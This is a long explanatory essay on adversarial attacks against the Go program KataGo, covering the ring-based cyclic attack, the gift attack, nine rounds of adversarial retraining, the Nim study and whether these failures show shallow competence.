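Researchers have asked since at least 2023 how a Go network counts liberties. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the program Leela Zero that focuses on ladders, asks whether some counting mechanism could explain why the cyclic attack works. One reader suggested looking first at how the network counts eyes. A group needs only two eyes, so the network has fewer cases to distinguish than with liberties.

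One study of KataGo itself looked for the combinations of stones that influence its estimate of who will win. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones in every possible combination and measured how the estimate changed. If $v$ is White's advantage according to the network, the joint effect of two stones $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

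where each term gives the advantage when only the listed stones out of the chosen set are on the board. If the stones matter only separately, the result is zero. The same approach extends to larger combinations, and Zhou and colleagues found that 80 to 85 per cent of them had a negligible effect.

This method is poorly suited to large rings. Each extra stone doubles the number of boards to evaluate, so ten stones require 1,024 boards and a ring of forty would require about a trillion. Zhou and colleagues therefore studied only ten stones at a time and treated the rest of the board as fixed. They were also looking for simple patterns that recur across many games, and they regard combinations of many stones as usually specific to one position. A large ring is a combination of many stones, since removing any one of them breaks the ring.

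Researchers have come closer to describing the steps a network follows in a much simpler game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels represent the boxes' planned movements, and other parts extend those plans from square to square. On one very large level, the plan faded before the network could extend it past 10 or 15 squares, and the network failed. After the researchers altered its weights to strengthen the plan, the agent was halfway through the level by step 100. A comparable account for Go would show how the network evaluates a ring step by step and let someone predict the effect of changing a particular step.

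Much recent work on board games has focused on chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching, among other methods, to investigate how a network represents future positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes another 2026 study, which traced a chess network's tendency to avoid aimless knight moves to a single component. That network has about 5 million weights, compared with nearly 47 million in the 2022 KataGo network. These methods could in principle be applied to rings, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to identify the algorithm a Go network uses to judge them.

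## Attempts to train the weakness away

If KataGo misjudges rings because it met too few dangerous ones in training, more examples should help. But a network that learned only those examples, rather than the general concept, would beat the old adversary and still lose to a new one that built its rings a little differently. Beating the old adversary is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the concept. A harder test is to train a new adversary against the repaired network, and the retrained humanoid runner failed that test.

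### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022 David Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring-making adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides, so it learned from the results what happens to such rings. Go players online kept finding other ring positions that it misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

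These are small shares of a very large number of games. The totals on KataGo's training site average about 49 training positions per game. On that basis, the run produced roughly 18 million games in the following year, and about 14,000 of them would have started from ring positions even at the original share.

Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary won none of 50 games against the KataGo network of May 2023 when that network used 32 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the network won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the same adversary even without search. But when the team trained the adversary further against this network, it moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and started winning again.

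*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports further attacks on two later networks. The table lists the results in order. The last column is the total compute used for the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the total compute used for KataGo.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
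| June 2022, no ring training | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original adversary's share of KataGo's training compute is 10 per cent here, not the 14 per cent that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The rate at 100,000 visits is based on only 40 games.

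Each row has a different adversary, and some learned better than others, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse at defending rings. After its starting point, the big adversary had trained only against networks later than the one of December 2023, but it still beat that network in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary, which had trained specifically to beat KataGo networks from that period, won 27 per cent.

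The continuous adversary settled on a difficult variation of the attack when an easier one was available. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's retraining had left it few other ways to win. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this variation by hand against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how he finally succeeded by combining the last threat to the ring with a threat to capture a different part of the same group. He then tried the big adversary's plan, which is mostly to make a larger ring, and beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

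In February 2024 KataGo's training began to include positions from the continuous adversary. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 65 per cent against the December 2023 network to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network. This correction took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps. Perhaps the earlier training on rings had helped, or one narrow, repetitive shape is easier to learn. But the correction didn't protect KataGo from larger rings. The big adversary needed 293 V100 days of training beyond its starting point, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train its victim.

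The paper's introduction reports that a retrained ring-making adversary won 92 per cent of games against KataGo's defended network, after training with 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. It gives no visit count, but the figure most likely comes from a search smaller than 4,096 visits, because win rates fall as KataGo searches more and none of the cyclic attacks on the retrained networks reached 92 per cent at 4,096. Comparing it with the original adversary's 97 per cent at 4,096 visits would make the retraining look almost useless, although it made KataGo considerably harder to beat.

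### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary starting from a version of the original saved before it had learned to make rings. They hoped it would find a new attack, and it did. It won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6 per cent as much compute as that network. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

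The attack depends on an exchange that Go players call "sending two, returning one". A simplified version needs three points in a row. Outside the row, point 1 touches only the victim's stones, and points 2 and 3 touch only the adversary's.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | victim | empty |
| Victim adds a stone | empty | victim | victim |
| Adversary captures both stones | adversary | empty | empty |
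| Victim recaptures, if the rules allow it | empty | victim | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the rule against repeating a position stops the victim from recapturing immediately, as in a ko. The adversary then fills point 2, and point 3 becomes a secure eye. If the adversary's surrounding group already had one eye, it now has two, which makes the dead group alive again.

The victim had nothing to gain by starting this exchange. Even if the repetition rule had allowed it to recapture, that would only have restored the original position. If the victim had left the three points alone, the adversary's group would have stayed dead.

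In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. From about move 117 the adversary plays stones inside KataGo's territory that correct play would capture. At move 206 KataGo first leaves two stones open to capture, which is harmless at that point, and it does so several more times. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on leaving stones open to capture there is a serious mistake. KataGo makes that mistake at move 344. The adversary captures the two stones, KataGo cannot retake, and the adversary's group is alive by move 347. The same thing happens on the left side at move 366, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

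Tseng and colleagues find the mistake so strange because KataGo had trained under this repetition rule, and one of its inputs marks moves that the rule forbids. But when KataGo decides whether to add the second stone, there is no forbidden move to mark, because its own first stone still occupies point 2. The mark can appear only after the adversary has captured both stones, so KataGo would have to search two moves ahead to benefit from it earlier.

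Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions stayed the same when he switched between versions of the repetition rule, although the version used can decide whether the group lives. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, and similar shapes occur fairly often in real games where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless.

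The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work at 1 visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. He could set up the shapes without much trouble, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. The team thinks the attacker has to balance the values of moves across the whole board, so that KataGo rates the gift as worth playing but doesn't search it long enough to find the result. A cyclic attack doesn't need this balance, because the attacker benefits whenever KataGo searches less near the ring.

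Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions too, so ring training probably did not create the fault. But the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits, presumably because it had learned to set up these positions only against the network it was trained to beat.

KataGo's training also began to include gift positions in February 2024, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. KataGo had learned to handle this adversary's positions, but Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against the repaired network, so we don't know whether KataGo learned how the repetition rule works or only to avoid one shape.

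### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining relied on people to choose the positions, and positions with rings made up a tiny part of it. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more aggressive defence. They began with the 2022 network as the victim and the original adversary as its opponent. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary, froze the victim, and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times.

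The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its ordinary skill. In earlier trials, too many games against the adversary had made the victim noticeably weaker. The victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. The victims' training data included all previous rounds, so they did not have to forget an old attack while learning to stop a new one.

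At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training against. Few reached 100 per cent, and all remained vulnerable at very low visit counts. The final victim also beat the adversaries from every earlier round, but it often lost to the last adversary, the only one in the series it had not trained against.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final victim with two adversaries from outside the series, which never had access to the intermediate victims.

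| Adversary | Final victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| "Atari" | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| "Stall" | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| "Stall" | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The paper's introduction reports a 90 per cent win rate for the last adversary in the series, again without a visit count. That adversary won only 59 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, so the higher figure must come from a weaker setting of the same victim.

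All of these adversaries used rings. This is most striking for the atari adversary, whose training started from the same ring-free version as the gift adversary's. Even after the victim had practiced against rings for nine rounds, a new adversary still learned to beat it with them. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these games, describes one game in detail. The adversary gets the victim to build a large ring held together partly by *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can still connect through the other side. The adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding the ring and leaves many of its own stones in atari. Then it threatens to split the joints. The victim connects them, and each connection uses up one of the ring's liberties. At move 222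 the victim fills one liberty too many, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the stones in atari.

The stall adversary passes on its first few turns, and the team isn't sure what this achieves. KataGo could win at once by passing in reply, but a default setting prevents it. Turning that setting off defeats this adversary when it plays Black, though a new adversary would probably have found another way to attack.

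The atari, stall and gift adversaries won games even when they searched far less than their victims. Against victims using 512 visits, they won between 13 and 29 per cent of games with no search at all, and between 55 and 91 per cent with 64 visits. They could not have done this well against such strong programs by outcalculating them.

The successive adversaries in the main series used variations of the same idea. The first put a small living group inside the ring, and the second made the inner group very large. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed territory of its own and let the victim come in and cut off part of it. In rounds seven and eight, it built ko fights into the inner group. The last adversary used four stones in a small diamond. A person would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, and someone who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how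 to stop the rest, but the victims had to learn each in turn.

The last adversary also worked against KataGo's December 2023 network, which was not part of the experiment. It won 66 per cent of games when that network used 256 visits and 36 per cent when it used 4,096. The two networks had trained on different collections of rings, one from people and one from adversaries, but both still had the same weakness.

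### Wu's reply: rings come in too many kinds

Wu thinks the particular ring an adversary uses doesn't mean much. In his view, the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are still cyclic attacks, and each adversary uses whichever version it happens to find first. Once it has a version that works, it has little pressure to find others.

He points out how many tactically different situations involve a ring. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may have another ring inside it. It may have no eye, a small eye or a big one, and eyes of different sizes lead to different capturing races. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against a group outside it, trying to make eyes, or both. Each group has its own number of liberties, some of which an opponent can fill only after a preparatory move or by winning a ko.

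Even ten of these features, with two possible values each, would give 1,024 combinations, and liberty counts have many more than two values. Nine adversaries, or a few dozen handwritten positions, would cover very little of that range. The failure of nine rounds is therefore weaker evidence against adversarial training than it first appears, because training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might still work.

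But Wu also says that ordinary capturing races come in an enormous number of kinds too. Some are hard even for professionals after lifelong study. KataGo handles most of them well because self-play explores them thoroughly. Wu thinks too little of that knowledge carries over to races that involve a ring, which leaves flaws even in cases that people find simple. The team's results are consistent with this part of his explanation. The variety of rings would be much less of a problem if the network could apply what it already knew about liberties and eyes to a group that closes on itself.

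### What the defences achieved

The networks did learn something general. The final victim of the nine rounds lost only about 5 per cent of its games to KataGo's continuous adversary, which it had not played before. That result alone could mean that an adversary trained against one network was bad at steering another's play. But the victims from the first four rounds did progressively better against the same adversary, which suggests that training on some rings improved their defence against others. The improvement stopped after the fourth round.

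The defensive training weakened ordinary play only slightly. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against the final victim, a gap of about 107 Elo points, but the victim was still far stronger than any human.

How much harder the defences made an attack depends on the comparison. All nine rounds of the victim's training took 282 V100 days, whereas the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Finding a new adversary therefore takes much more compute than defending against a known one. The 26 per cent in the table uses a larger total for the victim, which includes the original training of the 2022 network and all the adversaries used to improve it. An attacker who wants to beat a finished Go program still needs much less compute than it took to build the program.

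The defences made the biggest difference when the victim searched deeply. Once the original adversary could beat the 2022 network using a little search, it quickly learned to beat the same network using thousands of visits. The atari adversary won 60 per cent of games against its victim at 256 visits after 500 V100 days, sooner than the original had against the 2022 network, but then made little progress beyond 1,024 visits. Two independent attempts both finished with win rates of 5 per cent or less at 4,096 visits.

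Those low rates might have risen with more training. The original adversary had also stalled before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict from the atari adversary's training whether it would do the same with more compute. The last adversary in the series had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, yet it won 42 per cent of games at 65,536. The final victim therefore had weaknesses that a large search did not correct, although finding them took an attacker that had practised at length against earlier victims.

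More search normally makes a network stronger, so Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search each defended network needed to win more often against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. Against the strongest adversaries, it needed more extra search than against the copy, even though the adversaries are far weaker players. The network was therefore using a lot of computation on a problem that a person would not have found hard.

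A program fails their strictest standard, *human robustness*, if a person of ordinary skill, given some of its moves to play, would consistently and deliberately choose much better ones. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses which moves to hand over, and the person doesn't know what is coming. Every defended network failed this test. Against most of the cyclic attacks, an amateur could capture the few stones inside the ring before the ring itself was in danger, and against the gift attack, an amateur would keep the two stones.

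The word "deliberately" excludes accidental resistance. Beginners, for example, waste moves capturing dead stones and sometimes remove the ones an adversary needs.

The retraining experiments were meant to show whether the networks would memorize positions or learn a general concept, and the results fall between the two. The networks sometimes resisted adversaries they had not trained against, so they learned more than a list of positions. However, what they learned did not hold up when an attacker changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. More examples might eventually fix this, but nobody has shown how many it would take.

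### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network in these experiments was the last of a smaller type, and KataGo had a stronger one at the time. According to KataGo's update log, the project released the first network of a larger type on 2 May 2024 and expected that type to be much stronger. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks because they would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their own modified copy.

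KataGo has changed a great deal since then. By the spring of 2026, the latest network from its main training run had learned from about a third more data than the one of May 2024. If ring positions stayed in the mix throughout, the period of training that included them had more than doubled, measured by data. In March 2026 the project released a stronger network that an outside researcher had trained, mostly on KataGo's public data, and in April it announced a new large model. By August it had also released transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, promises fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. This is a vendor's claim about general play, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable to rings.

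KataGo's developers have kept looking for blind spots. *Extra Networks*, the project's page of specialised models, mentions training to correct particular misjudgements, which continued through 2025. It also warns that one very small network may be especially weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, which Go networks in general already have trouble with. The warning doesn't mention rings, but a cyclic attack exploits weaknesses in the same skills.

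As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a new adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The current networks may resist rings much better, or they may lose to a version of the attack that nobody has tried. Their greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show which is true, because the 2022 network was also superhuman and still lost. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was retrained from an older one, so a new test could also start from an existing adversary. Each training game would take more computation, though, because the current networks are larger.

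## Do the failures show shallow competence?

The existence of a winning attack on a Go program shows that the program plays imperfectly, but it isn't by itself evidence of shallow competence. Every player, human or machine, makes mistakes in some positions, and an opponent who knew which ones could win.

An idealised version of self-play does lead to unexploitable play, so self-play may seem to offer more protection than this. In *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player game with finitely many strategies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach strategies that no opponent can exploit. The averaging matters because a learner that trains only against its newest version can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, always beating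 its last version and never becoming harder to beat. If it instead plays the best reply to its whole history, the shares of rock, paper and scissors in its past play each approach a third.

Nobody can run the ideal version in Go because finding the best reply to even one opponent is too hard. Training only nudges the network towards moves that did a little better in positions that it and its recent versions happen to reach. Tseng and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that facing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. The network could then settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. They point to other methods that aim more directly at unexploitable play. One beat professional poker players, and another learned to play Stratego, a board game with far more possible lines of play than Go. Tseng and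 colleagues did not test these methods in Go.

The ring attack is consistent with the view of Czarnecki and colleagues that real games become more transitive as players improve, since two of the three players in its circle of results are a novice and an adversary that ranks as a novice. But greater transitivity among strong players doesn't mean that such gaps close near the top, because strong players can form a neat ranking among themselves and still lose to somebody far below them.

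The ring attack is informative because it takes so little skill. An amateur can carry it out, and a near-beginner might find the saving move that KataGo misses. Retraining the network against some rings also leaves it vulnerable to others. If KataGo had lost instead to a forty-move combination that only another superhuman program could find, we would have learned almost nothing about whether it understands groups.

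The compute needed for an attack also matters. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker who trains with as much compute as the victim's developers used should be able to win half the time, because any program wins half its games against a copy of itself. Their attacks on KataGo and its retrained versions took about a quarter of that compute or less.

### Does KataGo count as superhuman?

After Kellin Pelrine's wins in 2023, one online commentator argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet. He had first made the stronger claim that Go had been "un-solved", but others objected that Go was never solved, because its result under perfect play was never known. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "superhuman" describes how a program does against ordinary opponents or against the opponent best able to beat it. KataGo was superhuman by the first standard but,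 in 2022, plainly not by the second.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, offer better terms for describing an agent's competence. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows well. An *expert* finds the best move in every position that can arise in legal play. Strictly, the 2022 KataGo network was neither, because the adversary beat it from an empty board. The terms are more useful as two ends of a scale. KataGo was close to a champion against anyone who played normal Go, but further from being an expert than its results suggested.

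Before the attack, the commentator in the online argument had been certain that programs like KataGo had learned what liberties, living groups and dead groups are, since Go has few concepts and these are the basic ones. He took the attack as evidence against the hypothesis that capable learners converge on the same natural concepts.

Another participant replied, in line with Wu's double-counting hypothesis, that the faulty way of counting liberties is easier to program. Code that explores connected points has to record which points it has already visited. Without that record, the code is shorter and fails only on loops. On this account, KataGo learned a concept similar to the correct one that was easier to compute and gave the same answer in nearly every game.

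The commentator left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many errors that every repair would leave another to find. In later experiments, researchers found a new attack after every repair they tested. But nearly all of those attacks used rings, so the errors are numerous but not spread throughout the game.

### A missing concept with no adversary

Zhou and Riis studied a much simpler game, Nim, in which anyone can check whether a program has learned the concept it needs. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the winning moves by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves an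 even number in every column.

Here is their starting position with five heaps:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The eights and ones columns are odd, and taking the whole heap of 9 makes both even. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game, and its policy head gave that move a probability of 97.9 per cent.

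The program did much worse in a position that differs only in the fourth heap, which has 5 counters instead of 7. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy head gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The value head correctly rated the position after that losing move as bad, but the program still did not choose the winning move after more than 4 million simulations. Judging by the winning move's share of the visits, the search had tried it about nine times.

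With more heaps the network got worse at telling winning positions from losing ones:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than chance. With seven heaps, the policy head was also barely better than chance, even though an ordinary computer could list every position in the game within moments.

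To find out whether self-play or the network was at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables in the five-heap game. The tables chose the best move about twice as often as the network did. A lookup table has no concepts, so this result shows that the training loop works when the learner can memorise each position. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence, because the best strategy in the changed game is to take one counter every time, which is easier to learn than almost any other rule.

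The study, since published in the journal *Machine Learning*, was small. Its program used a modest recurrent network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and Zhou and Riis say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

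In a follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained networks on correct replies in Nim with 20 heaps. A network that received only the current position did badly, but one that also received the previous position learned the winning reply. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6, written in binary, show why the previous position helps. Every column has an even number of 1s. If the opponent cuts the 5 to 1, only the fours column changes, and taking four from the heap of 6 makes it even again. The player can tell which columns to change by comparing one heap before and after the move, without counting the whole board.

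This shortcut works only if every column was even before the opponent moved. A player could therefore win every game from a good start and still be unable to tell who is winning in a position it hasn't seen before. Riis also proves that a restricted kind of shallow network cannot do the full calculation on boards of unlimited size, but the networks in his experiments were not of that kind. His results do make it likely that some of the original failure came from the network's input rather than from self-play.

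Nim shows that a self-play program can miss a short, general rule even without an adversary, but it is weak evidence of how much KataGo missed. If you cover one heap in Nim, you can't tell from the other heaps who is winning, so a network without the rule can only memorise or guess. In Go, most of the board is still informative when a corner is covered. A Go network can therefore judge most positions well while lacking a concept it needs in a few, and KataGo's network plays like a weak professional even without search.

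### The case for deeper competence

KataGo judges similar positions correctly when no ring is present, so it can't merely have memorised shapes, with no workable way to judge whether a group is safe. But its competence could still be shallow, because a network that had learned only patterns that are reliable in ordinary play, and nothing more general, would also get the ordinary positions right and the rings wrong.

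Dangerous large rings are also extremely rare, so self-play did little to train the network to handle them. That explains the failure well but doesn't show that the network had the concept. A general concept is useful largely because it applies to cases one has never practised. An amateur who has never met a large ring in danger can still trace its edge and count its liberties.

The comparison with an amateur needs some caution. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks virtually every time. They support this by explaining the correct moves, which are easy, but they report no trial in which amateurs faced the positions without warning. The adversary's low rank on a public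 server is only indirect support, because its human opponents may seldom have let it build a ring. Amateurs would surely miss the danger sometimes, but it is hard to believe that they would miss it as regularly as KataGo did.

The most serious objection is that the ring-making adversary played about a million games against a frozen victim, a program that could not learn from any of them. At an hour each, that many games would take a person more than a century of playing day and night. No human champion has ever faced an attack like that, so we don't know what it would find. The commentator who doubted that superhuman Go programs exist was relying on intuition in thinking that a weak player could never exploit the chess champion Magnus Carlsen in this way, since nobody can run the experiment.

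A person also wouldn't keep losing to the same trick, whereas a frozen network keeps making the same mistake. High win rates such as 97 per cent therefore partly reflect the decision to freeze the victim. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that would update the victim during an attack, which would make the contest fairer.

But freezing the network cannot explain why it made the mistake in the first place. Pelrine also beat a bot that neither he nor the adversary had trained against. The comparison with people looks worse for KataGo when both can adapt. After researchers retrained KataGo, new adversaries beat it with different rings. A person who has understood the warning doesn't need a separate one for every size of ring, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend.

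### Is it missing knowledge or failing to use it?

A system can fail at a task even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does with that knowledge. Someone who says "I swimmed" usually knows that the right form is "swam". Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know something about gravity, so they probably drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

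Other failures persist even when the test is fairer. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, perhaps because its throat isn't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught one sign language, and it still never acquired the grammar. Firestone recommends removing whatever might prevent a subject from showing what it knows, then checking whether it still fails.

If KataGo has the competence to judge these positions correctly, very little can be hiding it. The network receives the whole board, and its value head directly estimates who will win, so no difficult action is needed to express the judgement. That estimate is wrong. The error also appears in positions that people built by hand, with no opponent manipulating the game. More thinking time does help, as it would with a slip, but in some positions a billion visits were not enough.

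The network's limited depth is a better candidate explanation. People lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited, although they know the grammar. A network with a fixed number of layers might likewise have learned how to judge a group but have too few layers to do so for a long ring. The victims from the nine rounds of retraining are evidence against this. They had the same number and size of layers as the 2022 network, but they learned to defend rings that it had lost. The 2022 network could therefore have learned to defend those rings but hadn't, so the ring error is mainly a failure of competence.

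Still, the 2022 network does respond to cyclic shapes, since closing a ring changes some of its activations across the entire board. It misjudges how the ring affects the group's safety. Tseng and colleagues' claim that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn, is therefore too strong.

### Testing for the concept of a living group

Suppose a program really had the general concept of a living group. It should judge many kinds of group correctly, and its verdict should not depend on details that make no difference to safety. What it knows about familiar groups should carry over to strange ones. If it did have a gap, a limited set of examples should close the whole gap. KataGo's networks from 2022 to May 2024 do unevenly on these tests:

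| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Superhuman play, and correct verdicts on surrounded groups without a ring | Mostly passes |
| Consistency | Swapping two stones greatly changes the evaluation of a ring that is dead either way | Fails |
| Transfer | Skill at ordinary capturing races carries over poorly to races with a ring | Mostly fails |
| Repair | Training on some rings improves defence against others, then stops helping | Partly passes |

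The inconsistency may extend beyond rings. Zhou and Riis cite work by Lan and colleagues in which changing a position could make KataGo choose a worse move, even though the best move stayed the same.

Neural networks learn everything slowly, so it would be unfair to mark KataGo down for needing thousands of games where a person needs one explanation. A fairer repair test is whether practice with some rings also fixes its mistakes with others.

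In 2023, one participant in the online discussion predicted that the network would keep learning to defend against rings in one corner, losing to rings in another, and forgetting the first lesson while learning the second. In the nine-round experiment, the victims did not forget the earlier attacks, but they had trouble generalising from them.

### Separate verdicts for the athletes and for KataGo

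The simulated athletes had shallow competence in dealing with opponents. The runner could still run when it had no information about the adversary's position, so in Firestone's terms its falls were failures of performance. But a runner also has to know how to respond to a blocker, which includes knowing that one lying on the ground out of reach is no threat. The runner had learned responses that suited upright opponents, and those responses made it fall when the opponent did something else. Retraining changed which adversaries could beat it but left it just as easy to beat. This is weak evidence about stronger agents, since, as Tseng and colleagues note, these athletes performed below human level.

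KataGo's 2022 network had shallow competence with large rings, and retraining up to May 2024 reduced the problem without removing it. But the evidence doesn't support calling its understanding of groups shallow in general. The network's way of judging groups worked in almost every game people played with it over several years, and supported play that no human could match in a normal even game. Apart from those involving rings, the attacks that trained adversaries found mostly stopped working once KataGo searched more than about a thousand positions per move. The case for a more general shallowness would be much stronger if new adversaries found failures that didn't involve rings and survived a deep search.

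## Is a misjudged board concept compatible with one objective of winning?

A Go program that misjudges rings could still be choosing every move in order to win. Suppose it has two candidate moves in a hypothetical position.

| Move | True chance of winning | Program's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A: take points elsewhere | 5% | 99% |
| B: save the ring | 90% | 97% |

A program that always plays the move with the higher estimate chooses A and loses 19 games out of 20. It badly overestimates A because it treats the ring as safe, but there is nothing wrong with how it chooses. If someone corrected that one number and changed nothing else, the same program would play B, although its estimate for B is also too high. The aim is intact and the belief is false. ("Belief" here means only an estimate that guides the choice of moves. It doesn't imply that the program is aware of anything.)

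The move alone doesn't show the program's aim, though. A program built to lose, with perfectly accurate estimates, would also play A, and a program with no overall aim might too.

### Habits that produce the same move

Suppose training gave the network many habits, such as surrounding weak enemy groups, leaving alone groups that look safe, and taking the biggest open area. Each habit grew stronger because it tended to go with winning. In the position above, the ring looks safe, so the network leaves it alone and plays A. It never compares the chances of winning after A and after B.

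Training could easily produce this, because it rewards moves that work, whatever process inside the network produces them. An early KataGo network escaped some traps through a crude habit of defending too much. Stronger versions dropped the habit. They may have started defending only when it improved their chances of winning, or they may have learned a more refined habit.

To tell the two accounts apart, we need situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

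| Observation | One aim with a false belief | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|
| More search | The program switches to B once the search reaches the capture | It goes on leaving the ring alone |
| Editing the position | Its move changes when the effect on the result changes | Its move changes when the look of the groups changes |
| Comparing the two heads | The policy head favours the moves that the value head rates highest, even where both are wrong | The heads come apart in unusual positions |
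| Play once the danger is obvious | It turns to other ways of winning | It carries on as before |

### What more search changes

The best evidence concerns search. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits in six positions where its last chance to save its ring came only three moves before the capture.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo chose a correct move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 6 |
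| 50,000 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 of 6 |

In the sixth position, KataGo still chose a wrong move with a million visits but a correct one with 2.5 million. In each of the six positions, once it had found a correct move, it chose correctly at every higher number of visits. The ring was already on the board in each position, so the improvement can't come from forming fewer rings.

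The program changes its choice once the search has looked far enough, as it should if the program is comparing estimated results. A fixed habit of leaving safe-looking groups alone would not change with deeper search. The comparison can also be quite sensitive to the capture. With the invented figures above, suppose the search gives a value of zero to every line of play after A that ends in the capture, and 99 per cent to the rest. Once slightly more than 2 per cent of those lines end in the capture, the average for A falls below B's 97 per cent and the program switches to B.

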